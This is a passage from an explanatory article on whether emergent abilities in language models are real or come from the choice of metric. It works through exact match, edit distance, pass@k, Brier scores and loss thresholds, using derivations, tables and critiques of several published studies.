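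Ten runs per size also give only a rough estimate of the odds of success. If half of all runs would succeed, the standard error of the measured share is 16 percentage points. It makes sense to use repeat runs for the two models on either side of a suspected jump. If some runs of the smaller model succeed and some runs of the larger one fail, the odds change over a wider range of sizes than the gap between the two models.

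## Whether the choice of metric creates the jump

Tests of arithmetic often use exact match, which gives no credit for an answer with even one wrong digit. A model could get more and more digits right while its score stayed near zero. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported jumps come from metrics like this one and not from sudden changes in the models.

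Their argument starts from the loss on each token, which falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting a token right is exp(−loss), so it rises smoothly too. If an answer has n tokens and errors are independent,

accuracy = (probability of a correct token)^n

A model that gets half of its tokens right would score 3% on five-token answers, and one that gets 90% right would score 59%. These scores assume that token errors are independent, though Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not. Edit distance gives partial credit, because it counts the tokens to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. The first model would average 2.5 wrong tokens out of five, and the second 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues also attribute apparent jumps to small tests, on which a low score can look like zero, and to a shortage of large models.

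### Tests on language and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues asked the four sizes of GPT-3 then publicly available from OpenAI (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters) to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. On four- and five-digit answers, exact-match scores stayed low and then rose sharply with model size, while the same answers improved steadily when scored by edit distance. When the researchers generated more test problems, even the smallest model scored above zero, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

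However, four models are too few to show that a curve is smooth. The two largest are 1.4 OOM apart in training compute, so a sudden change between them would be invisible with any metric.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that few BIG-Bench metrics produce jumps, with at most five of the 39 having high breakthroughness scores. In a hand-labeled list of emergent abilities, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for over 92% of the cases. These are also the most common metrics on BIG-Bench, so the 92% is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence is that BIG-Bench scores many tasks with several metrics, and the jumps rarely appear under the others. Some jumps may also be due to chance, since 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families allow up to 88,000 combinations.

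Finally, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose suddenly. In another, Transformers got steadily better at classifying handwritten characters, but their scores jumped when an answer counted only if every character in a set was classified correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps reported in language models. The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities.

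### Longer answers move the curve without narrowing it

The formula also has a consequence for the transition width. The derivation below is original and does not appear in the paper. It uses training compute instead of parameters, which makes no difference for GPT-3 because every size trained on the same number of tokens. Suppose that

chance of a correct token = exp(−A / C^α)

where C is training compute. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

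exp(−nA / C^α) = exp(−A / (C / n^(1/α))^α)

The right-hand side is the one-token curve with compute divided by n^(1/α). A model therefore needs n^(1/α) times as much compute to do as well on n tokens as on one, and the midpoint moves up by

shift = log₁₀(n) / α

The transition width is 1.34 / α for any curve of this form. It doesn't depend on A, so replacing A with nA leaves it unchanged.

The table compares n = 1 and n = 5 for α = 0.4, with the one-token midpoint at 10^22 FLOP:

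| Training compute (FLOP) | One token right | All five right | Average wrong tokens out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 4.9 |
| 10^21 | 17.5% | 0.02% | 4.1 |
| 10^22 | 50.0% | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 10^23 | 75.9% | 25.2% | 1.2 |
| 10^24 | 89.6% | 57.7% | 0.5 |
| 10^25 | 95.7% | 80.4% | 0.2 |
| 10^26 | 98.3% | 91.7% | 0.1 |

The midpoint moves up by log₁₀(5) / 0.4 = 1.7 OOM, to 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The one-token curve rises from 10% to 90% between 5.0 × 10^20 and 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the five-token curve between 2.8 × 10^22 and 6.2 × 10^25. Both widths are 3.3 OOM, so in this model exact match delays the rise but does not change its width.

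The five-token curve can still look sudden if the largest model tested was trained with 10^24 FLOP. That model would score 58%, while a model trained with 10^21 FLOP would probably get no correct answers on a test of 2,000 problems.

Requiring five correct tokens doesn't sharpen the rise. For the five-token score to rise from 10% to 90%, the one-token score only has to rise from 63% to 98%, less than half as many percentage points. But the last gains before 100% take the most compute, and on this curve the two effects cancel exactly.

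On other curves they cancel only partly. If the chance of a correct token follows a logistic curve, requiring an exact match on five tokens makes the transition 25% narrower, and a very long answer makes it only 30% narrower. If tokens have different values of α, the whole answer's width falls between those of the sharpest and the most gradual token. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for reasoning in several steps: easy steps speed up the early growth, and the hardest step later holds it back. Correlated errors mostly reduce the shift, because an answer whose tokens are always right or wrong together behaves like a single token.

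GPT-3's scores on two-digit addition do not fit the formula, under which −ln(accuracy) should fall on a log-log chart with a constant slope of −α. The 2.7B, 6.7B and 13B models score 8.9%, 11.9% and 55.5%, which gives an α of 0.14 for the first step and 2.0 for the second. Answer length cannot explain this change because the number of tokens cancels out. GPT-3 also writes most numbers below 1,000 as a single token, so exact match usually requires few correct tokens on this task. The sudden improvement must have another explanation, such as a real change in the model or luck in a single training run.

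### Metrics that do narrow a transition

A cut-off can make a gradual improvement look sudden. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Barak, 2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly once they are close to a meter.

How quickly the athlete's success rate rises depends on how much the jumps vary. Suppose the average height rises by 10 cm per OOM of practice and individual jumps have a standard deviation of 2 cm. The athlete goes from clearing 10% of hurdles to clearing 90% while the average height rises by 2.56 × 2 = 5.1 cm, so the transition width is 0.5 OOM. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, it would be 2.6 OOM. The cut-off in the autoencoder experiment works the same way, so the score rises sharply only if the errors on different images are similar.

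Allowing repeated attempts can also narrow a transition. The metric pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p follows the formula above and every problem is equally hard, the width falls from 1.34 / α with one attempt to 0.26 / α with 100 and 0.14 / α with 10,000. Real problems differ in difficulty, which weakens the effect.

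Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured this on 128 GSM8K problems. They used snapshots of Pythia models that cover about five OOM of compute and fitted

−ln(pass@k) = E + B / C^α

Here E sets the ceiling, exp(−E). The fitted α rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000, so the width fell from 11 OOM to 3.6. Neither width is a good estimate for GSM8K itself. The one-attempt curve levels off at about 14%, although better models solve over 90% of the problems. With 10,000 attempts, a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. But the trend shows that the choice of metric can change the width as well as the midpoint.

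### When only a complete answer is useful

Barak accepts that many jumps disappear under a different metric but denies that all emergent abilities are a mirage. Real tasks often require a long chain of steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. Before anyone has solved such a task, we may not know how to break it into simpler parts on which we could track a model's progress. So even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we might not be able to predict which new tasks it will solve.

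A smooth edit distance can help with forecasting, but it may not be a sensible measure of whether a model can add. When the correct sum is 5,432, an answer of 9,432 has only one wrong digit but is off by 4,000. This is a good reason to keep exact match for many purposes.

Hu and colleagues keep the strict metric and measure it more precisely. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a problem until r of them are correct, where r is often 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r / K. With a limit of about 100,000 attempts, the method can detect pass rates near 10^-5, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

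Researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and general text. They tested the models on HumanEval and on two BIG-Bench tasks, Date Understanding and Emoji Movie, in which a model names a film from a row of emoji. Emoji Movie is a well-known example of emergence, but its pass rates rose smoothly below the apparent threshold. Pass rates on all three tasks roughly followed exp(−c / parameters^α).

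The table shows the forecasts for the largest model, from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters:

| Task | Training data | Measured pass rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | code and text | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie | code and text | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

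The paper's headline error, 0.05% of the true value, is the smallest of its four forecasts. The worst forecast, on Emoji Movie, is 19% too high. The forecasts also cover only about 0.4 OOM of compute. They are good evidence that steady growth can look like a flat line at zero, but every pass rate is below 7%, so they provide little evidence about the width of the full transition.

The estimate r / K is also biased upwards, because it gives too much weight to early lucky successes. If the true pass rate is 1% and r is 1, the average estimate is 4.7%. The relative error is larger at lower pass rates, so the start of the curve looks too high and the rise too gradual. Using (r − 1) / (K − 1) with r of at least 2 removes the bias, apart from the effect of the limit on attempts.

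Some tasks improved faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks with unusual patterns in the prompt, such as dates in a strange format. On five of them, α itself increased with model size, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, so the shape of the curve was unclear. A width estimated from small models would be too large for a task with accelerated emergence.

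They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for a task and that a better one takes over as the model grows. A curve based on two mechanisms fits the scores more closely, but it has twice as many parameters, and each task had only 20 questions. They describe their test of this explanation as superficial.

### Wrong options in multiple-choice tests

When the answer is a single letter, there are no tokens to multiply. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, look for another source of irregular scores. They tested five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated how strongly each item's score correlated with training compute at every stage of scoring. These are the results for ARC-Challenge:

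| Stage of scoring | Items with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct option | about 90% |
| Probability of the correct option among all possible text | about 90% |
| Probability of the correct option among the listed options | about 40% |
| Brier score | about 40% |
| Accuracy | fewer still |

The stages kept this order in 82% to 90% of the comparisons across benchmarks and families, depending on the type of correlation.

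The large drop comes when the wrong options enter the calculation. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 40% to the correct one of four options. If the other three get 20% each, the model is right, but if one of them gets 60%, it is wrong. The probabilities of the correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute grows, but models that give the same probability to the correct option can differ by several orders of magnitude in the probability they give to the wrong ones. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options for every item.

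The further drop for accuracy is partly a statistical artifact. An item's accuracy is either 0 or 1 for each model. If models are evenly spaced in log compute, even a clean switch from wrong to right has a correlation above 0.75 only when it happens in the middle half of the range. The earlier drop, from 90% to 40%, doesn't have this problem.

A benchmark's score can rise gradually even when its individual items are unpredictable. Averaging over thousands of items cancels much of the irregularity, and the correct option overtakes the others at different amounts of compute on different items, which spreads out the items' midpoints. Wrong options may therefore widen a benchmark's transition, even though they make each item harder to forecast.

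### Brier scores and loss thresholds

In the 2023 paper, scoring Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, a continuous metric, removed their jumps. For each item, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the option's true value, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out that this score can improve without any gain in knowledge. On a four-option test, a model that always gives 100% to option A averages 1.5, while one that always gives 25% to every option gets 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so only scores below 0.75 are evidence of ability. Du and colleagues calculate that if the 2023 paper divided its scores by the number of options, only the largest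 LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks. In that case, much of the smooth improvement may have come from less overconfident guessing.

They make a similar objection to using the probability of the correct option alone. In Meta's OPT models, the correct and incorrect options both became more probable for most of training and diverged only near the end.

Du and colleagues also trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested snapshots on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same pretraining loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start. Scores on MMLU, GSM8K, the Chinese exam C-Eval and a Chinese translation of GSM8K stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. Another 28 models, each trained with at most 9 × 10^21 FLOP, stayed near chance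 on the same four benchmarks.

On MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold remained when performance was measured by the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score was no better than guessing before the threshold. This is stronger evidence than a jump in accuracy alone, but it concerns only where the rise begins, and scores climbed gradually after that. The threshold of 2.2 also depends on the training text and how the model splits it into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to other model families.

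Learning to answer by letter could explain the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval, since a model that can't use letters will pick the correct one about 25% of the time. But RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt, improved from the start, which casts some doubt on this explanation. Du and colleagues think MMLU and C-Eval start later because they are harder. The letter explanation can't apply to GSM8K, which has no lettered options, but they did not try a continuous metric on it.

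### Jumps that remain in continuous measures

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

In repeated training runs by Zhao and colleagues, the Qwen2.5 0.5B runs that split into two groups by accuracy also split by loss on MMLU, and a statistical test rejected a single group (p < 0.001). In the mixture with 5% MMLU questions, separate groups were visible in the loss but not in accuracy. The loss on ordinary training text showed only one group. In these experiments, the continuous metric, MMLU loss, made the differences between runs easier to see, which is the opposite of what we would expect if accuracy had created them.

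*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports abrupt gains in small Pythia models that also appear in a continuous measure. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then jumped between one snapshot and the next. Most snapshots were 1,000 training steps apart. At that spacing, a jump at step 20,000 would span a 5% increase in compute, or 0.02 OOM.

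The researchers then tested what had changed inside the models. They copied the attention patterns of 16 attention heads, which select the earlier tokens a model uses, from the snapshot after the jump into the snapshot before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the jump reflects a real change in the model and not only the choice of metric.

But each main test used a single prompt. The jumps came at different times in different runs, and sometimes at slightly different times for different prompts, so an average over many runs or prompts would rise more gradually than any one of these curves.
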